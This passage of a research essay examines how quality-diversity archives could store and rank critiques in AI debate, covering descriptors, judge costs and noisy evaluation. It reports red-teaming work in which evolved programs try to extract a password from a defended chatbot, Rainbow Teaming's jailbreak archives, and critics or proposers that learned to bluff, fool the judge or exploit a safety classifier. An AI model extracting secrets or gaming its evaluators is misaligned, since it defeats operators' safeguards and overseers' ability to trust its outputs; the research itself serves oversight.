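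In a follow-up comment on the post, one of the researchers compared two ways to use extra critiques: picking the strongest attack on a solution, or averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques. Averaging had a large effect, but picking the strongest attack made little difference except on programming questions with a rebuttal round. This suggests that, at least on these questions, noise in the judge's scores was a bigger problem than a shortage of strong critiques.

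The setup may also have held the critic back. To save money, the researchers switched off the model's private reasoning, so the critic had to work out its objections in text the judge could read. It often alleged several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it.

### Quality-diversity in self-play

Other researchers have combined self-play with an archive in games where no judge needs persuading. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, had language models write small programs that compete with one another. They compared four ways of producing these programs:

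- **Repeated asking** shows the model an earlier program and asks for a new one, without saying how the earlier one did.
- **Performance only** keeps a single program per side and asks the model to improve it after each match.
- **Novelty only** keeps an archive per side and adds any program that is new, however badly it plays.
- **Quality-diversity** also keeps an archive per side. A program that is not new has to beat its nearest neighbour to take that neighbour's place.

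The method uses an embedding to find the stored programs closest to the new one and a language model to decide whether the new one is really different, so nobody has to define cells in advance.

In one test, the programs attacked a chatbot that held a secret password behind seven levels of defence. For example, level 3 blocks any reply that contains the password, and level 5 blocks requests that contain the words "password" or "secret". An attack succeeds only if it recovers the exact password, so persuasion isn't scored. Each of the four methods wrote 300 attackers. All four methods beat levels 1 and 2 every time. The table shows the median success rates over four runs of the attackers they found against the other levels.

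| Method | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Novelty only | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Performance only | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Repeated asking | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Repeated asking did far worse than the other methods. The performance-only method, which has no archive, came close to the full quality-diversity search on most levels, so much of the gain seems to come from telling the model how well its attempts did. The archive most clearly improved the combination of range and quality, which the QD-score measures. On that score, the full search's lead over the other methods was statistically significant.

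Level 7 combines the defences of levels 3 to 6, and no method beat it. The archives held attackers that could get past each defence separately, but the language model never combined them into a single attacker. An archive of critiques could have the same weakness if a refutation needs two observations that are stored in different cells.

Repeated asking did much better in the other test, a chase between a fast car that turns slowly and a slower but more agile target. Its best pursuer did about as well as the best from other methods, with no statistically significant differences between them. Dharna and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned good solutions from textbooks and public code. Similarly, repeated asking might be enough for critics to find textbook objections, such as a missing check for zero, but finding less familiar ones might require a search with feedback.

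### What to do with stored critiques

A search could supply a critic with instructions during the debate, examples to train on, or old opponents to train against. No published study has compared these uses in debate.

DebateQD gives its results to the model as instructions during the debate. The model needs no training, and people can read every instruction and remove bad ones. The method of Dharna and colleagues goes a little further by showing the model several stored strategies, with the result of a match, before asking for a new strategy that differs from all of them.

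Different instructions do not guarantee different behaviour, though. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) evolved separate roles for copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with fixed weights, and the roles became nearly identical. An archive of instructions would need a check that the resulting critiques differ, as well as the wording of the instructions.

**Training data.** Researchers could instead train the critic on stored refutations, so that it learns to raise rare objections without being prompted to. They could also train the proposer to avoid the flaws those refutations expose. The retraining experiments with Rainbow Teaming give some support for training the proposer, although a new search still found weaknesses after retraining.

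Training also copies the archive's mistakes into the model. For example, the critique that miscounted the random steps completely convinced the judge. An archive that ranked critiques by verdict would keep it, and a critic trained on that archive would learn from the false calculation. Instructions are safer in this respect because the critic has to work out the details afresh each time.

Training a model on its own output can also make that output less varied without anyone noticing. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) studied self-play in which one role writes reasoning problems and the other solves them. Progress stalled early in training, and standard measures of diversity did not reveal the problem. The paper suggests that this happens because the rules of a game limit the legal moves and define success, whereas a language model can keep writing questions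 without getting better at it.

A proposer that trains only against the latest critic can lose the ability to answer older ones. Keeping old critics in the training pool should reduce the risk of this and of the cycles of honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues described. The pool has to store the critic's instructions or saved copies of the critic, not finished critiques.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. Each round used MAP-Elites to evolve a program against the champions of all earlier rounds, and a language model wrote the mutations. MAP-Elites sorted the programs into a grid by how many processes they started and how much memory they covered.

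With only one round, each new program had a single opponent. The resulting specialists together beat or drew with 283 of 294 human-written programs, but any one of them beat only about 28%. With more rounds, the champions became better generalists but also more alike across independent runs, even though every round used an archive to keep variety.

These results suggest that training a debate proposer against a pool of past critics may make it more robust, because it has to withstand all of them. But a critic trained against a pool of past proposers may settle on an all-purpose style of attack and become less varied. The specialists together covered more opponents than any one of them did, so there is reason to keep them in an archive even after a better all-round critic appears.

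As the pool grows, each new opponent also matters less, so we have to choose which old ones to keep. Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* that the usual measures don't work well here. In a two-sided game, a high score may only mean that the opponent was weak, and a player may behave differently against each opponent.

Their solution is to have each player from one side face several opponents, then rank those opponents by how well they do against it. Players that produce the same ranking pose the same kind of challenge, and the method keeps the best player from each such group. In Pong and two chasing games, using tournament results to choose opponents produced better and more varied players than the earlier method, which compared only behaviour.

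Suppose there are three past proposers: one makes algebra slips, one skips cases and one misreads the question. Critics A and B both do best against the first and worst against the third, while critic C does the reverse. The method would treat A and B as duplicates, even if their critiques share no words, and would keep C and the better of A and B. Nobody would have to name the kinds of flaw in advance. In debate, however, the judge's verdicts would determine the order of each critic's results against the proposers. If the judge prefers long critiques, a critic that finds many flaws and one that pads its text could be grouped together.

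## Which features should sort refutations?

Descriptors determine which critiques compete for the same cell, and so which differences the search preserves. If the only descriptor is the step under attack, two critiques of that step compete even when they point out different flaws, and the archive keeps just one. No published study appears to have compared descriptors for refutations, so the case for each rests on theory, results from other tasks and worked examples.

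Suppose a proposer argues for speed cameras in a town:

1. The town put cameras at its ten worst junctions, and accidents there fell from 80 to 56 in a year.
2. So the cameras cut accidents at those junctions by 30%.
3. So cameras at all 200 junctions would cut accidents across the town by 30%.

A critic offers four critiques. The town's records support the first three and contradict the fourth.

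- A: "The town chose these junctions after an unusually bad year, so accidents would probably have fallen anyway."
- B: "Roadworks closed two of the junctions for months, so there was less traffic to have accidents."
- C: "At the other 190 junctions, few accidents involve speeding, so cameras may do little there."
- D: "The police stopped recording minor accidents last year, so the figure of 56 is too low."

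### What the critique attacks

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between two ways to defeat an inference that normally holds but can have exceptions. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion. In Pollock's example, an object looks red, but you learn it is under a red light. Red things also look red in red light, so the light gives you no reason to think the object isn't red, but it removes your reason for thinking it is.

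A, B and C are all undercutting. They show that the fall in accidents is poor evidence for the proposer's conclusion, not that the cameras failed. To rebut step 2, a critic would need evidence that the cameras made no difference, such as a careful trial of the same cameras on similar roads.

Formal argumentation, the study of how arguments attack and defend one another, adds attacks on premises. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) sets out the three kinds used in ASPIC+, a widely used formal system. An undermining attack contradicts a premise, a rebutting attack contradicts a conclusion, and an undercutting attack targets the inference between them. D is an undermining attack. Sorting the four critiques by kind of attack and by step gives this archive:

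| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undermining | D | Not possible | Not possible |
| Undercutting | Not possible | A or B | C |
| Rebutting | Not possible | Empty | Empty |

Step 1 is a premise and the other two steps are inferences, so only five of the nine cells can be filled. A and B both identify real flaws, but they fall in the same cell, so the archive discards one of them. D is false, but the archive keeps it because nothing else falls in its cell.

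The grid also depends on the choice of formal theory. *ABDA-NL* (2026) uses a relative of ASPIC+ that treats a premise as a rule with no antecedents, so an attack on a premise is a rebuttal. In that theory, the undermining row would disappear and D would move to the rebutting row.

The two systems also differ on whether a critic can directly attack a conclusion that follows strictly, without exceptions. For example, a drop from 80 to 56 is a fall of 30%. In ASPIC+, a critic who thinks the real fall was 10% cannot attack the percentage directly and has to attack the counts. *ABDA-NL* allows the direct attack and supports this choice with an experiment on how people evaluate arguments. So the same objection could belong in either of two cells.

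Sorting refutations by kind of attack is less useful for proofs. In ASPIC+, every attack must target either an uncertain premise or an inference that allows exceptions. *On the links between argumentation-based reasoning and nonmonotonic reasoning* (2017) calls a theory strict when it contains neither. A correct proof from accepted axioms is strict, so nothing can attack it. A faulty proof usually contains a step that is supposed to follow strictly but doesn't. Most refutations of proofs would therefore fall into one category, "this step does not follow", which is close to the catch-all complaint that the critic trained by Kenton and colleagues relied on.

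### A ready-made list of attacks

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) divides the three kinds of attack into 27 strategies. Its language-model agents debate questions without agreed answers, such as whether free will exists. Each agent keeps a structured record of its definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims. An agent that challenges another must name its kind of attack and its strategy.

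| Kind of attack | Number of strategies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining | 10 | Dispute the evidence; question an assumption; show that a definition is too broad |
| Rebutting | 6 | Give a counterexample; show that the evidence better supports another conclusion |
| Undercutting | 11 | Show that a step does not follow, that the reasoning is circular, or that a term changes meaning |

The list is detailed enough to use as instructions for a critic, but it would need editing first. Seven strategies concern ethics, and another four only make sense because these agents rate the strength of their own claims and record their own doubts. That leaves 16 for general use, and some of those overlap. For example, A and B both challenge an inference, which is undercutting, but they also offer another explanation for the proposer's evidence, which the list counts as rebutting.

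When the agents chose their own attacks, they rarely chose rebutting ones. In debates on free will, each agent made 24 or 25 challenges on average. About 60% were undermining and only 2% to 6% were rebutting, although rebutting strategies make up 22% of the list. An archive with a row for rebutting attacks would at least make the critic try them. But the figures cover two agents, one topic and one underlying model, and free will may offer few counterexamples.

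### Questions, errors and evidence

Another way to sort critiques starts from the form of the proposer's argument. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton catalogued common patterns of everyday argument and gave each a short list of critical questions. For an argument from correlation to cause, the questions are roughly whether there really is a correlation, whether it could be a coincidence, and whether a third factor could explain it. D denies the correlation, A suggests a coincidence and B names a third factor, so each gets its own cell. C belongs to another pattern, the argument from a sample to a whole population, where the main question is whether the sample is typical.

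Critical questions suit an archive because each argument pattern has its own set, so the grid contains only objections that could apply. But someone has to identify the pattern first, and a long argument may combine several. The patterns also fit everyday reasoning better than mathematical proof.

For technical claims, a list of common errors in the field is probably more useful. A statistician would classify A as regression to the mean, B as confounding, C as an unrepresentative sample and D as a measurement error. A list for algebra might include dividing by zero, missing a case and assuming the converse. Such lists already exist for some tasks. *ExecuCritic*, for example, has one with seven kinds of programming error. Each field needs its own list, though, and the archive will have no cell for an error that the list omits.

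The step that a critique attacks is the easiest feature to check, because the critic can quote the step and a program can find the quotation. Sorting by step helps spread critiques across a single argument. But step 4 of one proof is unrelated to step 4 of another, so what a search learns about a cell defined by step number doesn't transfer from one claim to the next.

Critiques can also differ in the evidence they use, such as a calculation, a counterexample or a quoted source. Giovannelli and Kent sort the evidence behind an agent's own claims as empirical, conceptual or expert consensus. Critiques A and C both rely on accident records, so sorting by evidence would make them compete even though they attack different steps. Sorting by evidence would be more useful in debates over a long text, where grouping critiques by the passage they cite would show which passages nobody had used. Unused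 evidence was a common problem in the human debates that Michael and colleagues studied.

Rhetorical style, which DebateQD uses, is the least suitable feature. The four critiques are all calm in tone, so they would compete for one cell, while an angry version of A would get its own cell.

| Descriptor | Which critiques compete | What the archive keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of attack | A, B and C | One of them, and D |
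| Step attacked | A and B | One of them, C and D |
| Kind of attack and step | A and B | One of them, C and D |
| Critical question | None | All four |
| Statistical error | None | All four |
| Evidence used | A and C | One of them, B and D |
| Rhetorical style | All four | One |

Critical questions and error types work best on this example because they classify critiques by the content of the objection. A practical way to test whether two critiques concern the same flaw is to check whether one correction would resolve both. Choosing the junctions at random would resolve A but not B, so the archive should keep them apart. No descriptor removes D, however, because descriptors sort critiques by the flaw alleged, not by whether the allegation is true.

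### How quickly the grid grows

It is tempting to use every feature at once, but the number of cells is the product of the number of values for each feature:

N = n₁ × n₂ × … × n_k.

Sorting refutations by three kinds of attack and three steps gives 9 cells. Sorting them by the 16 general strategies from Giovannelli and Kent's list, three steps and three kinds of evidence gives 144. For a proof with 20 steps, this second set of features gives 960.

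Samvelyan and colleagues ran 2,000 iterations on a grid of 100 cells, or 20 per cell. At that rate, a grid of 960 cells would take 19,200 critiques of a single proof. With fewer attempts, most filled cells would hold the first critique to land there, so competition would do little to improve quality.

It therefore seems better to build the grid from one or two features and store the rest as notes on each critique. Another option is to search with one set of features at a time. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) does something similar for robots. A language model proposes descriptors, and the method explores a restricted set of them in sequence. The paper notes that descriptors that seem relevant are easy to get, but ones that drive exploration and produce useful variety are much harder to find.

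### Labels from a language model

Sorting critiques by hand would be too slow for a large search. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) used a language model to sort the opinions, short stories and poems that their search evolved. To place a story between romance and horror, for example, the program prompted a model to name the story's genre and used the probabilities of the two answers to choose one of 20 cells.

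Six people then checked a sample of 140 texts, with two people independently labelling each text as one end of the scale, the other end, or neutral. The model agreed with a given person 73% of the time, as often as the two people agreed with each other. When the two people agreed, the model matched them 82% of the time, or 95% when their shared label was not neutral. Most of the disagreement therefore concerned borderline texts.

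Kinds of flaw may be harder to label than kinds of story. Whether a critique alleges an unjustified step or a hidden assumption often depends on its wording, and A and B have already shown that one critique can fit two kinds of attack. Using more features also creates more chances for error. If a model labels each of two features correctly 82% of the time and its errors are independent, it puts a critique in the right cell only 67% of the time. A mislabelled critique can displace a good refutation from its correct cell.

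Bradley and colleagues also tried embeddings, placing each text by how close its embedding was to descriptions such as "This is a positive opinion". On average, the labels agreed with people 68% of the time, compared with 78% for the language model in matching runs, but this covers only 20 texts per method. People also rated the texts from the embedding runs as much worse. This is weak evidence against sorting by embeddings, because the same embeddings also scored quality in those runs, and the search ended up producing texts that closely resembled the description of a good one.

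A poorly chosen label can also distort the text a search produces. When Bradley and colleagues sorted stories about a spy and a politician by which character was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two interacted. Similarly, a critic told to attack a premise might write a detailed complaint about a minor one without addressing a serious gap in the reasoning.

### Learning the features

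Some methods learn descriptors during the search, so nobody has to name the categories. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021) presents AURORA, which does this for robots. AURORA trains a neural network to compress the sensor data from each trial into a few numbers and uses those numbers as the descriptor. It retrains the network regularly as the search finds new behaviour.

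*Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) points out that retraining can change a stored solution's position. Two critiques that the archive once treated as different might later count as duplicates. AURORA also adjusts how far apart two solutions must be to count as different, raising the threshold when the archive exceeds its target size. The archive's size therefore depends largely on the chosen target and does not measure how many kinds of refutation exist.

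A more serious problem is that these methods learn how current solutions vary, and those differences may not be the ones that matter. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes this criticism of unsupervised descriptors. If a critic makes only two kinds of objection, a network trained on its output will learn to separate variations of those two, such as long and short complaints about unjustified steps. The network can't learn a category the critic has never used, because it has no examples of one.

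Ding and colleagues instead learn descriptors from people's judgements of similarity. They show a person three solutions and ask whether the second or the third is more like the first. If the person chooses the second, training adjusts the descriptor to reduce

max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃)),

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the positions of the three solutions, D is the distance between two positions and m is a margin. With m = 1, the loss reaches zero once the third solution is at least 1 further from the first than the second is. The method collects new judgements as the search goes on, because judgements about poor early solutions may not apply to later ones. Ding and colleagues report that it matched hand-made descriptors on standard robotics and navigation tasks and beat unsupervised ones.

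*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) varies the question slightly, asking people which two of three items are most alike and which two differ most. It reports that its method gets better results than Ding and colleagues' method.

Neither method appears to have been tried on arguments, where "similar" can mean several things. If people are asked whether critique B or C is more like critique A, one might choose B because A and B both attack step 2, and another C because A and C both use accident records. A more specific question, such as whether B or C would be answered by the same correction as A, should give more consistent judgements. But when the claims are technical, experts would have to answer it, and they could probably write a list of common errors in less time.

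A fixed list with an "other" category therefore seems the better starting point for refutations. Critiques in "other" would show where the list is incomplete. Learned descriptors could then help group them, and a person could decide whether a group should become a named category.

### Choosing the category before or after writing

Rainbow Teaming chooses a cell before writing a prompt for it. Bradley and colleagues tried both this order and the reverse on poems, using GPT-4 to write, label and rate them. The archive had 25 cells, one for each combination of five forms and five moods, and each search ran for 200 iterations.

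In the first version, the program prompted for a poem that differed from its parent in form and mood, then labelled the result. It reached a QD-score of 130, compared with 76 for 200 poems written without that instruction. But some cells stayed empty, including some for limericks. In the second version, the prompt also named the target form and mood, which helped fill those cells. However, this did only about as well as requesting a new poem for each combination without an archive of earlier poems. The archive gave an advantage only with an older version of GPT-4.

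Labelling refutations after they are written thus reproduces the critic's habits, and a critic that rarely writes rebutting attacks will leave that row empty. Choosing the category first avoids this but, as in Rainbow Teaming, risks labels that don't match the refutations.

The two orders can be combined. The program requests a category, the critic writes a critique for it, and a separate model labels the critique without seeing the request. The critique competes in the cell that matches its label. If that isn't the requested cell, the program records a failed attempt for the requested one. This requires an extra model call for each critique, but it prevents one objection from filling several cells under different names.

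### Cells that should stay empty

In red-teaming, a full archive is a success. Each cell describes a way the target model might misbehave, and with enough effort the search could fill nearly all of them. But in debate, the claim may be true and the argument sound, and then every cell should stay empty.

Suppose the town picks 100 of its 200 junctions at random and puts cameras there. Over the next two years those junctions have 30% fewer accidents than the others, far more than chance would explain, and the proposer concludes that cameras would probably help at the rest too. The random choice rules out A, both groups have similar roadworks, and the sample is typical of the town. The archive still has the same five usable cells, but the critic can now fill them only with inventions like D.

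A search that tries to fill every cell will find invented critiques if the judge sometimes accepts them. Suppose the judge accepts one invented critique in ten, and the search makes 20 attempts per cell. The chance that a cell gets a spurious refutation is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, so even when the argument is sound, the search would fill four or five of the five cells.

The free will debates contain hints of this pressure. The nearly constant number of challenges suggests that the agents used almost all of a fixed allowance whether or not they had good objections left. In one version, a model judged the exchanges on logic alone and rejected about a third of the challenges. In one exchange, an agent defined free will as responding to reasons without being coerced, then cited experiments in which people respond to reasons. Its opponent called this circular. The first agent answered that defining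 a term and testing whether something meets the definition is normal scientific practice, and the judge upheld this defence. A search that sorted critiques without checking them would have stored the rejected challenge under circular reasoning.

One remedy is to require every critique to pass a validity check before it can enter any cell, even an empty one. Only critiques that pass then compete on quality. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* uses a success condition in this way and describes it as relatively easy to design, since a robot either completes its task or doesn't. The check is harder to design for refutations. A program can confirm a counterexample or a division by zero, but for most other objections the check is only as reliable as the judge. Even if the judge accepted only one in a hundred invented critiques, 20 attempts per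 cell would still give each cell an 18% chance of a spurious entry (1 − 0.99^20).

The archive can also record "no flaw of this kind found" in a cell, along with the number of attempts made. This distinguishes cells the search has examined from those it has never tried. If the search later finds a valid refutation, it can replace the entry. The search would also have to replace Rainbow Teaming's preference for weak cells with a rule that favours cells with few attempts and gradually stops trying those where many attempts have failed.

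The critic also needs a reason to report that it found no flaw. Kenton and colleagues' critic stopped confirming correct solutions because only rejections earned reward. Giovannelli and Kent use a score that could help, though they use it for evaluation, not training. A challenger gains 1 point if the judge upholds its challenge and loses half a point if the judge upholds the defence. If reporting no flaw earned 0, a critic trained on this score would gain on average from any challenge with more than a one-in-three chance of success. Raising the penalty to 3 points would raise that threshold to three in four, but the critic would then also withhold real flaws that it was unsure of or expected the judge to miss.

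It also helps to keep two archives. The first covers a single claim and should be mostly empty, since most arguments have few flaws. The second covers many claims and stores the best example of each kind of refutation, or an instruction for finding it. The search should try to fill empty cells only in the second archive, where it can keep looking for a claim that really has the flaw. Circular reasoning, for example, may be absent from a hundred proofs but will appear in some other one.

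## What must the judge decide, and how often?

In an ordinary debate, the judge decides only whether the proposer's answer stands. An archive of refutations requires four decisions about each critique: whether the alleged flaw is real, whether the flaw defeats the claim, which category the critique belongs to, and whether it is better than the critique already stored in that category. The judge must make these decisions thousands of times during a search, which takes a lot of time or compute and creates many chances to accept a false critique.

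### Four separate decisions

Suppose a critic of the first speed-camera argument adds, "One of the ten cameras started working a week late." The town's records confirm this, but a week's delay at one junction hardly affects a comparison of yearly totals, so the critique doesn't defeat the claim. Critique D, that the police no longer record minor accidents, would defeat the claim if it were true, but the records contradict it.

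Categorizing a critique doesn't require knowing whether it is true. A model can tell that D alleges a measurement error without knowing whether there was one. In the fourth decision, the judge must choose the better of two critiques, so one wins even if both are false.

A verdict on the proposer's answer doesn't settle any of these questions. The judge that Kenton and colleagues used decides whether the final answer is correct, not whether the reasoning is sound. A critique that exposes a real gap in the argument for a correct answer should therefore lose. If the answer is wrong, a critique that invents a flaw can win without making the verdict wrong. Judging only the answer makes sense for training a proposer to give correct answers, but an archive that ranked critiques by these verdicts would store some false ones and discard some true ones.

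Asking the judge about the critique itself is safer. The program can also get the judge's verdict on the solution without any critique, because if the judge already rejects the solution, a rejection after reading the critique is weak evidence of the critique's quality.

### Counting the calls

Suppose an archive has 100 cells and the critic writes 20 candidates for each. The judge compares every candidate with the stored critique three times in each order, because models often favour whichever text comes first or second. One claim then needs

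100 × 20 × 3 × 2 = 12,000 comparisons.

The exact number is slightly lower because the first critique in an empty cell has no rival, so it enters without any check. Three votes on whether each critique is valid would add another 6,000 calls. A training run with 1,000 claims would need 12 million comparisons even without the validity checks.

Rainbow Teaming ran for 2,000 iterations. Samvelyan and colleagues report seven model calls per iteration, four of them to the judge, for a total of 14,000 calls per run. Each call handled a batch of prompts, usually 16, so the 20 iterations per cell produced about 320 candidates per cell, and the judge made up to 128,000 individual comparisons. A run typically took about two days on a large cluster of GPUs. That much computation is easier to justify for one target model than for every claim in a training run.

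Sharing an archive of strategies across claims spreads the judge's work over them. Suppose the search tests 2,000 candidate strategies on 30 claims each, with eight verdicts per critique. This takes 480,000 verdicts but is done only once. Trying the best 100 strategies on a new claim then takes 800 verdicts instead of 12,000 comparisons, so the shared archive needs fewer judgments in total after 43 claims. However, the 30 test claims may include few or none with the flaw a strategy targets, so a good strategy for a rare flaw could score badly.

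DebateQD shares its strategies in this way. Its tournaments take up to 408 debates per generation at four debates per match (6 × 17 × 4), and up to 8,160 over 20 generations. Reedi and colleagues don't specify how many questions a match covers, but their formula for the win rate averages over several debates, which suggests a match may use more than one. If each match covered all the training questions, the maximum would be 24,480 debates with three questions and 816,000 with 100.

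Each of those verdicts took little compute. The judge wrote a single character, 1 or 2, and the program read the probability that the judge gave to each. These probabilities show, without repeated sampling, how strongly the judge favours one side. But a judge that answers immediately cannot check anything first, and when Kenton and colleagues switched off their judge's reasoning, their critic learned to bluff.

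### How search magnifies mistakes

As the example of the randomly chosen junctions showed, even a small error rate adds up over many attempts. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of invented critiques and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 gets through in a given cell is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

Suppose a claim has three real flaws, each in its own cell of a 100-cell archive, and the search finds all three. It would also put invented critiques in about 90 of the other 97 cells. Only about 3% of the stored critiques would then be real, even though the judge correctly rejects 95% of the invented critiques it reads.

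To keep the chance of a spurious refutation in a given cell below 5%, the judge could accept only about one invented critique in 1,000. To keep the chance of one anywhere in the archive below 5%, with 5,000 invented critiques, the judge could accept only about one in 100,000.

Treating the attempts as independent is a simplification. If the 50 attempts are rewordings of one objection, the judge may accept nearly all of them or nearly none, and the chance that it accepts at least one is much closer to 5%. But once a false critique enters the archive, the search can use it as a parent, and its descendants may carry the same error into other cells.

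### What repeated votes can fix

Repeated votes help when the judge's mistakes are random. If the judge has a 5% chance of accepting any invented critique each time it reads it, requiring two votes out of three lowers that chance to 0.7%.

A judge might instead always accept one kind of invented critique, such as one that cites an impressive but irrelevant theorem, and always reject the others. If 5% of invented critiques are of that kind, the error rate on a single vote is again 5%, but further votes on the same critique give the same result. The table compares the two judges after 50 independent attempts in a cell.

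| Votes per critique | Random mistakes: chance of a spurious refutation | Consistent bias: chance of a spurious refutation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 92% |
| 3 | 30% | 92% |
| 5 | 6% | 92% |

Real judges make both kinds of mistake. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight verdicts on every solution, but the proposer trained without a critic still learned to fool the judge. Swapping the order of two critiques removes the known bias from their order, but not a preference for length or confidence.

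Using different models as judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Samvelyan and colleagues checked their evaluators on 100 responses, which four of the authors also labelled as safe or unsafe. Two people agreed 83% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with a person 81% of the time, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, 78%. The two models agreed with each other 79% of the time.

These figures suggest that the models were about as reliable as people on that sample. They are weaker evidence about the responses a search would select, because a search keeps whatever the judge rates highly, including responses it overrates. In the same paper's cybersecurity experiment, the automatic evaluation classed every prompt in the archives for all four target models as a successful attack, a score of 1.00. Human experts, who assessed only one run per model, gave the archives for two of the models 0.92 and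 0.94, and those for the other two 0.80. They therefore rejected up to a fifth of the apparent successes in an archive.

### Re-testing the elites

Noisy evaluation is a familiar problem in robotics, where the same controller may walk well in one trial and fall in the next. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, point out that MAP-Elites tends to keep lucky solutions because it evaluates each one only once.

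The same would happen with critiques. Suppose 50 critiques in a cell would each win half of the judge's verdicts in the long run. If each gets eight verdicts, there is an 83% chance that at least one wins seven or eight of them. The archive would keep that critique as its elite, although it is no better than the other 49.

Flageat and Cully therefore redefine the goal. They treat a solution's fitness and descriptor as quantities that vary from one evaluation to the next. The search should maximise

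Σ E[f(x_c)],

the sum of the elites' average fitnesses, with each elite in the cell that matches its average descriptor. They compare several ways of estimating those averages.

| Method | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sampling | Evaluates each new solution a set number of times | Spends as much on poor solutions as on good ones |
| Adaptive sampling | Gives more evaluations to promising solutions and challenged elites | Has to run largely one step at a time |
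| Archive-sampling | Re-tests every stored solution in each generation | Spends evaluations on elites that nothing has challenged |
| Deep-Grid | Keeps several solutions per cell and lets new ones replace them | Struggles to settle on the best solutions |

In adaptive sampling, which Justesen and colleagues introduced in 2019, a new solution can replace an elite only after receiving as many evaluations as the elite has had. The method drops unpromising solutions before they reach that number. Each challenge also triggers another evaluation of the elite. Suppose a critique enters the archive after winning seven of eight verdicts, but would win half of them in the long run. After 20 challenges, it will have won about 17 of 28. Its average will have fallen from 88% to 61%, so a better critique can then replace it.

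Re-testing can also show that an elite is in the wrong cell. *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020) calls such elites "drifting elites" and notes that moving them leaves empty cells. Later versions of adaptive sampling keep spare solutions in each cell to fill these gaps. For critiques, drift would happen when a labelling model first classifies an objection as circular reasoning and later as an unjustified step.

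*Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) reports that adaptive sampling needs fewer evaluations than fixed sampling but converges much more slowly than ordinary MAP-Elites. Flageat and Cully favour methods that can run many evaluations at once. They also argue that methods should be compared using the same number of evaluations per generation, not the same number of new solutions. By that standard, a search that has each critique judged eight times should produce only an eighth as many critiques per generation as one that has each judged once.

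Deep-Grid avoids re-testing by treating the solutions in a cell as a sample of how well that kind of solution performs. This assumes that similar solutions have similar fitness, which is often untrue of refutations. Suppose a proposer claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The critique "try n = 40" refutes the claim, because the result is 1,681, or 41 × 41. The critique "try n = 39" is almost identical but fails, because the result is 1,601, which is prime.

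After the search, Flageat and Cully evaluate each cell's solution 512 times and build a corrected archive from the median results. Doing this for 100 critiques would take 51,200 verdicts. A smaller check would still be worthwhile, since scores recorded during the search tend to be too high. But repeated verdicts won't expose a false critique that the judge consistently accepts.

### Comparisons or scores?

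The judge can compare two critiques directly or give each one a score. Samvelyan and colleagues prefer comparisons for two reasons. Earlier research found that language models agree with people more often when comparing two answers than when grading one. And once a solution reaches the top of a fixed scale, no later one can score higher, so the archive stops improving.

Samvelyan and colleagues tested this by replacing the comparisons with scores from Llama Guard. The search with scores did better when Llama Guard evaluated the results, but worse when GPT-4 did. It also soon reached the maximum score in many cells and then rarely changed the archive, whereas the search with comparisons kept finding replacements. They conclude that the search with scores had come to exploit Llama Guard.

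However, the experiment changed both the judge and the judging method, since Llama 2 70B made the comparisons and Llama Guard gave the scores. A fairer test would use the same model for both. The result still shows why a search needs a second evaluator that plays no part in it, because Llama Guard's own scores would have made the weaker search look better.

Dang and colleagues argue instead for scoring each new prompt separately in RainbowPlus, which stores many prompts per cell. If a cell holds 50 prompts and the search proposes 20 more, comparing each new prompt with each stored one takes 1,000 comparisons, while scoring the new ones takes 20 calls. The score is the probability that a judge model calls the response unsafe, and the threshold for entry is 0.6. They accept that comparisons suit archives with a single prompt per cell, where 20 new prompts need only 20 comparisons, not counting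 repeats.

The scores were useful beyond showing whether a prompt had passed the threshold. Against Llama 3.1, with one set of starting prompts, the highest-scoring prompt in each cell succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 73% for the median-scoring prompt. But the search used the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 as its judge, and the final evaluation used the 8-billion-parameter version. The two models may well share mistakes because they come from the same family, although Dang and colleagues call the evaluator independent.

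For refutations, it makes sense to check validity with absolute verdicts, then compare the critiques that pass. With 2,000 critiques per claim and three votes each, the validity check takes 6,000 calls. If 100 critiques pass, comparing them takes at most another 600. The total of 6,600 is little more than half the 12,000 calls needed for comparisons alone, which don't check validity.

The continued improvement that Samvelyan and colleagues value may do harm here. Once a critique clearly exposes a real flaw, making it more persuasive adds little and gives the search more chances to exploit the judge. When comparing critiques, the judge should therefore decide which explains the flaw more clearly and verifiably, not which is more convincing.

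### When a critic helps a weak judge

All these budgets depend on the judge being able to use a critique. Elasky and colleagues tested when judges can do this, using five pairs of models in which the debater was stronger than the judge. Their main baseline was consultancy, in which the proposer argued for its answer unopposed. In debate, a critic also stated whether it agreed with the answer and explained why.

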